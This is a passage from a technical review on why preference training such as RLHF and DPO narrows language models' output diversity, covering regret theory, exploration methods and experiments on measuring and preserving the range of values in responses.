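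The policy amplifies preferences in the same way even when people barely care which response they get. If 51% of annotators prefer "Positive." to "Positive sentiment.", the policy produces the first wording 60% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.01$.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out, however, that two answers with exactly the same score keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, and lowering $\beta$ does not change it. To make two good answers equally likely, the developer has to score the rarer one higher by $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between their reference probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues base their remedy on this condition.

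Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising the expected reward, and treats the penalty as only counteracting the collapse. The formula supports the second account of the direction of each term's effect, because without the penalty the policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring answer.

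But Slocum and colleagues have a narrower complaint, which also holds. The penalty combines two quantities:

$$\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta H(\pi).$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the policy's output is varied. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when the policy produces outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. A single coefficient, $\beta$, weights both terms, so raising it to get more varied answers also keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The proposed method, soft preference learning, gives the two terms separate weights.

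Exaggerating the majority's preference is sometimes useful. If the other 40% of labels come from careless annotators, it removes their mistakes, as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues note that annotators disagree on 37% of comparisons in Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, and that much of this may be random error. But the Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish careless labels from a real conflict of values, so training that removes mistakes also suppresses the minority's values.

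### What resetting the reference model does

The formula describes one round of training. Over several rounds, the outcome depends on whether the developer keeps the original reference model or resets it to the latest policy.

If two answers start out equally likely, 60% of people prefer the first, and $\beta$ is 0.5, each round of training multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the first answer rather than the second by $1.5^2 = 2.25$.

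| Rounds completed | Favoured answer's share, reference reset | Chance that two samples differ, reference reset | Favoured answer's share, reference fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 43% | 69% |
| 2 | 84% | 28% | 69% |
| 3 | 92% | 15% | 69% |

In this example, annotators split 60 to 40 in every round, and the reward model learns the same score gap each time. The policy keeps moving because each reset applies the same preference again to a model that has already shifted towards the preferred answer. After $t$ rounds, the result is the same as a single round with the original reference model and a penalty of $\beta/t$. Three rounds with the penalty held at 0.5 are therefore equivalent to one round at about 0.17.

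The narrowing also means that, after three rounds, a developer needs more than three times as many labels as at the start to get the same number of comparisons between the two answers.

Resetting the reference model also carries mistakes into later rounds. Suppose faulty labels in the first round reverse the preference, so that the favoured answer drops to 31%. A correct second round brings it back only to 50% with resetting, but to 69% with a fixed reference model, because in that case the first policy does not affect the new target.

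Fu and Xue (2026) saw such a decline in *TPMM-DPO*. They ran three rounds of DPO on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, with a larger reward model as the simulated annotator and 10% of the labels reversed at random. When they reset the reference each round, performance peaked after the second round and fell after the third. To address this, they instead made the reference a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far. Without a term encouraging the averaging weights to stay spread out, the weights tended to settle on a single policy, and the final model beat the starting model in 63.0% of comparisons rather than 68.4%. The decline fits the argument about inherited errors, though a policy exploiting the reward model's mistakes could show the same pattern.

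A fixed reference model limits how far the policy can move, so a developer may reset the reference to let the policy move further than one round allows. Lowering $\beta$ would also do this, and the developer would then know how weak the penalty had become.

### Ties and random drift

The formula gives the end point of perfect training, but not how training gets there. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) model training as a continuous flow of probability between answers and track the ratio of the probabilities of two equally correct answers. They find that the outcome depends on the training method.

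STaR, which trains a policy on its own correct answers, favours whichever correct answer is already more common, so a small lead grows until one answer has nearly all the probability. GRPO, which scores each answer against the average of a group, keeps the ratio between the probabilities of correct answers the same on average. But each training step uses a limited batch of samples, so the ratio drifts randomly, and nothing corrects it if one answer starts to disappear. The drift is faster with smaller batches.

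They find that DPO training pushes two equally preferred answers towards equal probability. This agrees with the formula only if the reference model gave them equal probability, since DPO's implicit score measures change from the reference model. The result also applies only to ties. If annotators prefer one answer even slightly, the exponent $1/\beta$ amplifies that preference.

### Regret and coverage

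If a policy's output narrows, it may stop producing responses that annotators would have liked. Theorists measure the cost of this with regret, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds, usually with one comparison per round:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big].$$

Here $J$ is the KL-penalised objective computed with people's true scores, $\pi_t$ is the policy in round $t$, and $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximises $J$. By the identity above, each term equals $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi^*)$, averaged over prompts.

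The most important property of the total is how fast it grows. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million makes it ten times as large if it grows like $\sqrt{T}$, but only 1.5 times as large if it grows like $\log T$. Theorists write these rates as $O(\sqrt{T})$ and $O(\log T)$, leaving out constant factors, which matter a great deal here.

Regret does not penalize lost diversity, because the target $\pi^*$ is itself the narrow policy. A policy that gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time can therefore have zero regret.

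Coverage is how well the sampled responses include those the target policy $\pi^*$ would give. A common measure is the largest value of $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_s(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_s$ is the policy that generates the responses for annotators. If $\pi^*$ gives some response 90% of the time and $\pi_s$ gives it 0.1% of the time, this ratio is at least 900. Annotators will rarely see the response, so the reward model will be trained on little data about it.

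### The case for deliberate exploration

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that sampling from the current policy can fail for a very long time. Their example has one prompt and two responses, and the reference model almost never gives the better one. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a case in which online DPO has a constant probability of staying at least 1/8 below the best achievable value for $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 6 rounds at $\beta = 0.05$ and 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

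An example illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose there are two possible responses, the better one scores one point higher, $\beta$ is 0.05, and the reference model produces the better one once in 22,000 samples. One point multiplies the odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the optimal policy would produce the better response more than 99.99% of the time. But until that response is sampled, every comparison is between two copies of the other response and provides no information. With two samples per round, the better response takes about 11,000 rounds on average to appear.

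Xiong and colleagues had already argued that developers need a strategy for exploring. In their analysis, a response's score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The main policy writes the first response, and another policy, the enhancer, writes a second that makes the comparison as uncertain as possible given the labels so far. In the practical version, the enhancer is a variant of the main policy. Estimating uncertainty directly, as Asghari and colleagues do, takes a lot of computation for a large model.

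A related approach is optimism, or acting as if untested responses were as good as the evidence allows. The policy gets a high score if the guess is right, and the label corrects the mistake if it is wrong. The simplest version adds a bonus to each response's estimated score. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses an algorithm whose bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the response has been tried. A response with 400 trials therefore gets half the bonus of one with 100.

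Counting is no use when almost every response is new, so Xie and colleagues apply optimism indirectly. In their method, XPO, the current policy writes one response of each pair and the reference model writes the other. They then add a term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha \sum_{i} \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\tilde{y}_i$ is the reference model's response in round $i$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. Minimising this term lowers the probability of the reference model's usual responses as far as the labels allow, and the freed probability goes to responses with less evidence against them. It counts as optimism because the optimal policy satisfies $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = r - \beta\log Z$. If the labels fix a response's score, giving that response a lower probability implies a larger $Z$, and so a belief that something better exists elsewhere.

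Xie and colleagues prove that XPO comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value after a number of comparisons that grows with $C/\varepsilon^2$, with no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. The number $C$, called coverability, measures how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover every policy the model might learn. In the two-response example, $C$ is at most 2, because a distribution that gives each response half the time covers every policy.

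For a real language model, nobody knows how large $C$ is. The only bound that always holds is the number of possible responses, which is about $10^{470}$ for responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The theorem is therefore useful only if the policies the model can learn have a lot in common.

Li and colleagues show that some other bonuses do not encourage exploration. These bonuses favour reward models with a higher $\max_\pi J(\pi)$, the best value any policy could reach under the model's scores. Raising every score equally increases this value without affecting the Bradley–Terry loss or the optimal policy, so the bonus has no effect on the policy. Li and colleagues also prove that when any of several other divergences replaces KL, the bonus pulls the policy back towards responses the reference model already gives often.

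They propose a test that any bonus should meet, which is to push a response's probability up harder the rarer that response has been in past sampling. Their General Exploratory Bonus passes by adding a correction that depends on the reference model. XPO's term also passes when the reference model stands in for past sampling. Its upward push on a response is $-\alpha\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, which becomes less negative as the response becomes rarer under that model.

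Passing this test does not guarantee useful labels, because rarity is only a rough measure of uncertainty. A garbled string is rare under any reference model, but it would clearly lose a comparison. If the developer keeps using the reference model to judge rarity, a response can also keep its bonus even after annotators have compared it many times.

### The case for greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a greedy policy with no exploration bonus has regret of only $O(\log T)$. The policy treats the current score estimates as correct, solves the KL-penalised objective for them, and samples from the result. Unlike a greedy policy in the usual sense, it does not always give its top-scoring response.

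Their proof relies on the fact that the penalty keeps the policy random. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any set of scores satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta} \le \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le e^{1/\beta}.$$

Every response the reference model can write keeps a nonzero chance of being sampled. At $\beta = 1$, a response with a 1% chance under the reference model keeps at least a 0.37% chance, however badly annotators underrate it at first, so they will eventually see it again and correct its score.

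The penalty also reduces the loss from small errors in the scores. Without it, a tiny error can change which response ranks first, and the loss is roughly proportional to the error. The penalty makes the policy change smoothly, and the loss in each round is at most $1/\beta$ times the average squared error. After $t$ comparisons, the squared error is about $1/t$, which sums to roughly $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. If the loss were proportional to the error itself, it would be about $1/\sqrt{t}$ per round and about $2\sqrt{T}$ in total.

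Like XPO, their algorithm takes one response of each pair from the reference model, so it does not rely only on the current policy's variety. They prove a similar bound for preferences that no single scale can represent, including circular ones. In that setting, the target is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent.

The argument holds only if the reference model stays fixed. If the developer resets it, each round can shrink a response's probability by another factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$, and the guaranteed minimum falls towards zero.

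*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why plain sampling might be enough. If a batch of comparisons is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the target and covers it better, so the next batch is more informative. On-policy DPO then needs a number of comparisons proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, while a method that samples only from the starting model needs a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. For an error of 0.01, those factors are about 4.6 and 10,000.

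But the batch has to exceed a threshold that depends on how badly the starting model covers the target, and in the worst case this threshold grows exponentially with the distance between them. Kim and colleagues also assume that responses from the target policy $\pi^*$ vary in every feature that matters. This assumption holds less well as $\pi^*$ concentrates on one answer, so the narrowing that Slocum and colleagues describe also undermines the self-correction.

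*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) makes the strongest claim for greedy sampling. Kang judges only the response that the learned scores rank first, not the policy's whole range of output, and shows that the expected total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training runs. The proof assumes that the best response beats every alternative by some minimum margin. Scores close enough to the truth then pick the right response, and the chance of picking a wrong one shrinks exponentially as labels accumulate, so the expected regret adds up to a finite total.

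The margin must hold for every scoring function the model might learn, and near-ties violate this condition. If "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." are both available, for example, the best answer may score barely higher than the next. Kang interprets the condition as applying to responses that differ in a way people notice. The result is most relevant to a developer who wants one good answer to each prompt, and it doesn't guarantee that the policy will still produce the second-best one.

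### What happens as the penalty weakens

The theorems for and against greedy sampling are compatible, because both allow it to become exponentially slower as $\beta$ shrinks. The bound of Wu and colleagues contains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, and the failure that Xie and colleagues construct lasts for a time proportional to $e^{1/(8\beta)}$. The optimistic algorithm in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* also has logarithmic regret, but its bound grows only in proportion to $1/\beta$.

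| $\beta$ | Rounds for which plain sampling can fail (Xie and colleagues) | Factor in the greedy bound (Wu and colleagues) | Factor in the optimistic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no result | 7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | no result | 22,000 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 490 million | 20 |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ | 100 |

A greedy policy loses little at $\beta = 0.5$, but at $\beta = 0.01$ its guarantee is of no practical use because no developer will ever collect $10^{43}$ comparisons. Little has been proved about the wide range of values between the second and third columns, so plain sampling may do far better than its upper bound.

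The optimistic bound includes a factor called the eluder dimension, which measures how often a model that fits all previous responses can still be wrong about a new one. This factor can be very large for a flexible model. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removes it from the greedy bound but raises the exponential factor to $e^{2/\beta}$. Ignoring smaller terms, the greedy bound is then better when $e^{2/\beta}$ is less than the eluder dimension. If that dimension is a million, the greedy bound is better for $\beta$ above about 0.14. At $\beta = 0.1$, the dimension would have to exceed 485 million for the greedy bound to be better.

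This compares two guarantees, and the algorithm with the worse guarantee can still perform better. Wu and colleagues ran small simulations with six possible responses and found that greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimistic sampling. They set $\beta$ to 1, where theory predicts that greedy sampling should do well, so the simulations did not test the disputed range of $\beta$.

Ji and colleagues prove a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm when a label on one response gives no information about the others. They assume that annotators give each response a noisy score, which is easier to learn from than a comparison. With $K$ responses and $T$ rounds, regret must grow at least in proportion to $(K/\beta)\log T$, and their optimistic algorithm nearly achieves this. Once $\beta$ falls below $\sqrt{K/T}$, the penalty no longer helps and regret grows like $\sqrt{KT}$, as it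 would with no penalty. For 10,000 responses and a million rounds, this threshold is $\beta = 0.1$. A language model has far more than 10,000 possible responses, so any useful guarantee has to assume that labels on one response give information about others.

The effect of a given $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the scores. Wu and colleagues assume scores between 0 and 1, so no response can beat another more than 73% of the time. If some responses win 98% of the time, the scores must span four points, and the factor becomes $e^{4/\beta}$. Setting $\beta$ to 0.1 on that scale is equivalent to setting it to 0.025 with scores between 0 and 1. At the values of $\beta$ that Slocum and colleagues call typical, the analyses therefore support some deliberate exploration whenever the starting model rarely produces the best responses. If the starting model already gives good responses fairly often,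 neither the worst cases nor the exponential factors are a reliable guide.

### PILAF's rule for choosing pairs

DPO adjusts the policy to predict labels well, which is not quite the same as the adjustment that would raise the objective $J$. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) look for a way to sample pairs so that the two adjustments point in the same direction.

Let $\Delta^*$ be the true gap in score between two responses and $\Delta_\theta$ the gap according to the policy's implicit scores. A DPO update weights the pair by the error in predicted probability, $\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\Delta_\theta)$. An update that raised $J$ directly would weight it by the error in score, $\Delta^* - \Delta_\theta$. For small errors, the first is about $\sigma'(\Delta_\theta)$ times the second, where

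$$\sigma'(\Delta) = \frac{1}{2 + e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta}}$$

is the slope of the logistic curve. The slope is 0.25 when the gap is zero and 0.018 when it is four points. DPO therefore gives a pair with a predicted gap of four points about one-fourteenth of the relative weight it should have.

PILAF makes up for this by sampling such pairs more often. It uses two altered versions of the policy:

$$\pi^{+} \propto \pi_\theta\, e^{s_\theta}, \qquad \pi^{-} \propto \pi_\theta\, e^{-s_\theta},$$

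where $s_\theta = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit score. The first goes further in the direction that training has already taken, and the second goes part of the way back towards the reference model. For each prompt, the developer either draws one response from $\pi^+$ and one from $\pi^-$, or draws both from the current policy. If $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ are the constants that make the altered probabilities add up to one, the chance of the first option is

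$$\frac{Z^+Z^-}{1 + Z^+Z^-}.$$

This is always at least a half. The theoretical version also weights each prompt in the loss by $1 + Z^+Z^-$. The total weight on a pair $(y_a, y_b)$, in either order, is then proportional to $\pi_\theta(y_a)\,\pi_\theta(y_b)\,(2 + e^{\Delta_\theta} + e^{-\Delta_\theta})$. The last factor cancels the slope, so to a first approximation the DPO update points in the direction that raises $J$ fastest. Feng and colleagues also show that the resulting labels reduce statistical error most in the directions that affect $J$ most.

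How much this adds to the variety of pairs depends on the gap in implicit score. In the example with a 60% preference and $\beta = 0.5$, the policy after one round gives the favoured answer 69% of the time. Ordinary sampling then produces two different answers in 43% of pairs, and PILAF in 44%. If instead the gap is four points, $\beta$ is 1 and the two answers started out equally likely, the policy gives the favoured answer 98% of the time. Ordinary sampling then produces different answers in only 3.5% of pairs, and PILAF raises this to 34%.

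PILAF therefore mainly tests the policy's confident predictions. Its comparisons will expose the mistake if the policy is confident but wrong, but if the policy is right, many labels will only confirm preferences it could already predict. The derivation also assumes that the implicit scores are nearly correct, so the match between the two updates is least exact when the policy is badly wrong.

### What the theorems leave out

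Most of these theorems assume that each label arrives before the next pair is sampled. Wu and colleagues, for example, refit the model to all the data after every comparison. A developer who receives 25,600 labels at once has to sample all of those pairs before learning from any of them. Kim and colleagues analyse batches, and Xie and colleagues say that their guarantee still holds for larger ones, but regret is still measured over comparisons rather than time. A method that halves the number of labels and doubles the number of rounds looks better by that measure, yet it could take twice as long if each round means waiting for a vendor.

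The theorems also assume that people's preferences never change. Regret is logarithmic only if the error in the scores shrinks towards zero, which requires early labels to be as informative as recent ones. At Meta, however, Nie and colleagues found that a reward model lost much of its accuracy on new comparisons within about a month. If preferences keep shifting by some amount between batches, the error stays above a certain level and regret grows in proportion to $T$. Exploration then has to continue indefinitely, because responses that annotators rejected earlier may be worth trying again.

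Finally, the proofs assume perfect optimisation. Developers actually take a limited number of approximate training steps, so the resulting policy may lie outside the range that Wu and colleagues guarantee. A response can become so unlikely that it is never sampled. Common sampling settings can even reduce its probability to exactly zero. Asghari and colleagues, for example, limit each pick to the five likeliest tokens, which excludes any response containing a less likely token. Optimistic methods can also be difficult to optimise. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that XPO's extra term makes the loss harder to minimise, and they expect the difficulty to increase as $\beta$ approaches zero, where exploration is most useful.

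## Experiments on output diversity and how to keep it

The theorems describe a policy at the end of perfect training, so they don't show how much variety a real model loses or at what stage. Researchers study this by sampling many responses to the same prompt and measuring how much they differ. The result depends heavily on what they count as a difference.

### How to measure diversity

The simplest measures of diversity compare wording. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and the distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams in a set of responses divided by the total number of n-grams. The score takes little compute but ignores meaning. For example, it rates "The sentiment is positive" and "Sounds upbeat overall" as more varied than "The sentiment is positive" and "The sentiment is neutral" because the first pair shares no words, even though only the second pair disagrees.

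Embedding distance comes closer to measuring differences in meaning. A separate model, often Sentence-BERT, turns each response into a list of numbers, and responses with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two responses is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. This distance is 0 for identical responses and about 1 for unrelated ones. The diversity score for a set of responses is the average distance over all pairs. Embeddings capture subject better than stance, so arguments for and against raising the minimum wage can have a small distance between them.

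The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different responses. The researcher fills a table with the similarity of every pair among $K$ responses, divides it by $K$ and computes its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to one. The score is

$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

Sixteen identical responses score 1, and sixteen with nothing in common score 16. An eight-to-eight split between two unrelated answers scores 2, and a fourteen-to-two split scores about 1.5. Researchers often call the result the number of effective modes, but a score near 2 doesn't prove there are two groups. For example, sixteen responses that all differ slightly, with a similarity of 0.88 between every pair, score 1.9.

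Coverage of values is the share of candidate sets that contain at least one response expressing a particular value, such as respect for religious tradition. It is the most relevant measure for preference data because annotators can only choose from the responses they are shown. But someone has to decide in advance which values to look for.

### The loss at each stage of training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) used the first three kinds of measure to track output diversity through the training of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developer publishes a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after every training stage. They compared 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from summaries and code to fiction and contested questions. Each model wrote 16 responses per prompt.

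The checkpoints belong to three lineages that share a base model trained only to continue text. The Think lineage starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, here 2.3 million pieces of worked reasoning generated by two other models. It then goes through DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct lineage has the same three stages, but its fine-tuning examples are answers from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero lineage goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

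| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

In the first two lineages, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8, while the length-adjusted score for distinct n-grams held steady or rose. On a fiction task, the Think model's n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer tracking only wording would have concluded that the stories had become far more varied.

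A language model acting as judge also preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety in fiction, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, RL-Zero models got between 50% and 61% right, compared with 93% for Think.

Some of the variety was lost because there were fewer wrong answers. To find out how much, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance on six tasks with checkable answers, both across all 16 responses and among only the correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained among correct responses. On the maths tasks, 57% to 64% remained. On one coding task 38% remained, and on the other less than 10% did, because nearly all the loss there came from writing fewer faulty programs.

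Training is meant to remove wrong answers, but this also leaves annotators less to judge. A reward model learns something important from a comparison between a correct program and a faulty one, but if both programs are correct, the comparison may record only a taste in style. The loss of diversity is most worrying on prompts where people disagree. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's variety.

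All these figures come from sampling at temperature 0.6. Every model's responses would probably have been more varied at temperature 1, a common setting for collecting preferences. Think and Instruct each had only one DPO stage, on a fixed dataset, and RL-Zero had none, so the table doesn't show how repeated rounds of comparisons affect diversity.

### Training data or training method

Karouzos and colleagues attribute when the models lost variety to their training data. Think learned from two teachers and lost most of its variety while imitating them, which left little for DPO to remove. Instruct learned from more sources and lost more variety during DPO. They ruled out the written reasoning itself as the cause, because when they made the Think models skip it, accuracy fell and variety stayed low.

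But both lineages finished with about a third of the base model's variety, so the broader data changed when the loss occurred but hardly changed its size. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its variety. Retraining on broader data reduced that loss to the 38% shown in the table.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) studied the fine-tuning stage more directly in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They asked Qwen and Llama models of various sizes for stories and had a language model label each story's location, genre, main character and other features. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but instruction tuning reversed this trend. In the researchers' own fine-tuning runs, variety fell as the models fitted the tuning data more closely,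 and it fell further with more tuning examples. Larger models fit the data better, which would explain the reversal.

More fine-tuning data can also have the opposite effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared models with the people whose answers they were supposed to reproduce. It divided the model's collision probability $C$, the chance that two independent responses to a prompt match, by the human one. Suppose people split 60 to 40 between two answers, so that two of their responses match 52% of the time. If a model splits 95 to 5, two of its responses match 90.5% of the time, so the ratio is 1.74. A ratio below 1 means the model's responses are more varied than people's.

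On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four models they tested started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they measured how similar the programs' structures were, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some were too varied. Fine-tuning on enough human responses moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that

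$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)},$$

where $p$ is the distribution of human responses and $q$ the model's. A model that imitates people closely must therefore be about as varied as they are. If the divergence is 0.01, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1.

The two findings are compatible. Supervised fine-tuning moves the diversity of a model's outputs towards that of its examples, which may be more or less varied than what the model already writes. The theorem doesn't rule out a loss of diversity during preference training, where the target is the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective. That policy exaggerates majority preferences even with unlimited labels.

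Reinforcement learning with checkable answers gives evidence for both causes, data and method. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested the role of data. Models trained on sets of similar problems ended with less random output than models trained on random sets of the same size, at every size but one. As evidence for the role of method, *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that training reduced the number of different answers even to questions the model had never solved. Every answer to those questions had earned the same reward of zero, so the narrowing must have spread from other questions.

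Most of the loss in diversity probably comes from narrow examples in supervised fine-tuning, with preference training then removing much of the remaining variety. Measuring the two effects separately would require training the same starting model with each combination of two datasets and two methods.

To keep responses diverse after fine-tuning, Springer and colleagues separate the choice of what to write about from the choice of how to write it, and want fine-tuning to change only the second. During pretraining, they put a short description of topic, genre and content before each document, so the model learns to produce a wide range of descriptions. During fine-tuning, they show the descriptions but leave them out of the loss, so that training doesn't push the model towards the narrower topics of the tuning data. Given a prompt, the finished model samples a description, then writes a response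 to match. On the story task, this closed about 85% of the gap with the base model at 2.5 billion parameters. Developers have to adopt the method before pretraining, so they can't use it to fix an existing model.

### Why temperature does not widen the range of values

Developers who want more varied responses for people to compare usually raise the temperature. The best test of whether this brings in different values is a study from Meta, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and showed each person 20 of them. For each prompt, people chose among a standard Llama response and three responses that the researchers had selected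 to differ in values.

Most of the prompts concerned two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (such as religion and custom) to secular-rational values (reason and social change). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy). People's choices spread widely across both scales in all five countries, but the answers of 21 leading models did not. In English, nearly all the models' answers fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side, in a region that matched only 41% of people's scores.

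When each model gave four responses per prompt at temperature 1, the four included a traditional response for 15% of prompts and a survival response for 30%, averaged across models. Zhang and colleagues also tried temperatures of 0 and 0.5 and found no steady relationship between temperature and the values covered, probably because temperature acts on one token at a time. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", a model can open its reply in many ways and still recommend patience and talking to friends. A reply that draws on the person's faith requires an unlikely choice early on, followed by many tokens consistent with it.

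Their remedy, negatively correlated sampling, changes the prompt to ask one model for four responses at once "that represent diverse values", without naming any values. The model generates each response with the earlier ones in its context, so one secular response makes another less likely. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%. If all prompts were alike, a developer would need about 23 independent samples to reach 60% for traditional values and 9 to reach 53% for survival values. Since prompts differ, the true numbers would be higher.

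Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the wider choice helps training. They prepared three sets of responses to the prompts from PRISM: independent samples from one Llama model, the dataset's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. A simulated annotator based on GPT-4o picked whichever response was closer to a given value, such as tradition. They trained two Llama models on these preferences and measured how often the judge found the trained model's answers closer to that value than the original model's. This figure was close to 50% after fine-tuning on either of the first two sets, and around 70% to 90% after fine-tuning on the negatively correlated samples.

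One model with a better prompt beat 21 models without it. Companies that draw responses from a pool of model variants, as Meta did for Llama 3, may therefore not get a range of values, because different models can vary in style and skill but still lean the same way on values. Surprisingly, the new prompt also made it easier to teach secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured. If all the responses to a prompt are secular, an annotator who prefers secular values has no contrasting response to reject.

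The judge was right on 86% of hand-labelled pairs for one scale and 78% for the other. It both labelled the training data and scored the results, so a model that learned its quirks would look successful. This matters little for comparing the three sets of responses, because they all had the same judge. The training experiment didn't use human labels, so it shows what a model can learn from a simulated annotator with one fixed value. Zhang and colleagues later collected Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 human annotators.

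### Do prompted responses still represent the policy?

A response that a model writes when told to be different is off-policy in an important sense. It comes from the same parameters, but the prompt has changed, so it doesn't show what the model would say to a user. Annotators may therefore spend their time on responses that the policy would never give.

The training results remove part of this worry. After training on responses sampled with an instruction to be diverse, the models also changed their answers to ordinary prompts without that instruction. Labels on unlikely responses can evidently make a policy more likely to produce them, which is the purpose of exploration.

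Prompted responses are less useful than ordinary ones for correcting the policy's current faults. If a policy has learned to exploit the reward model with some stock phrase, the phrase will appear in its ordinary responses but may be missing from the prompted ones. A model asked for diverse values may also write a caricature of a traditional answer, and annotators who reject the caricature might have liked a better version. For the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, Zhang and colleagues combined three prompted responses with one ordinary response from Llama. This seems a sensible compromise, because annotators also judge what the model says by default. A developer can also compute how likely the policy is to give each prompted response to the plain prompt, which shows how much the set differs from the policy's ordinary output.

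The proportions of different answers in a prompted set aren't meaningful either. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models can describe a distribution but fail to sample from it. In one example, a model produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. Attempted corrections included prompts that told the model its own measured frequencies, showed it 20 examples with the right proportions, or walked it through a random draw. So if two of four responses are traditional, that doesn't indicate that half of people, or half of the policy's answers, are traditional.

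Elaborate prompts don't clearly beat a plain request for many answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares a plain request with verbalized sampling, which asks the model to state a probability beside each answer. On simple questions with many valid answers, with up to 100 answers allowed, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 92.4% coverage with the plain request and 93.8% with verbalized sampling. GPT-4o reached 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. But listing short answers is much easier than writing four thoughtful replies. On the story task, Springer and colleagues found that asking for several responses at once increased variety, but instruction-tuned models still produced much less of it than their base models.

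### What happens over repeated rounds

Very few studies measure diversity round by round, and none of those discussed here does so with fresh human labels. The two most relevant studies train models on maths and other problems with known answers, where a program supplies the labels.

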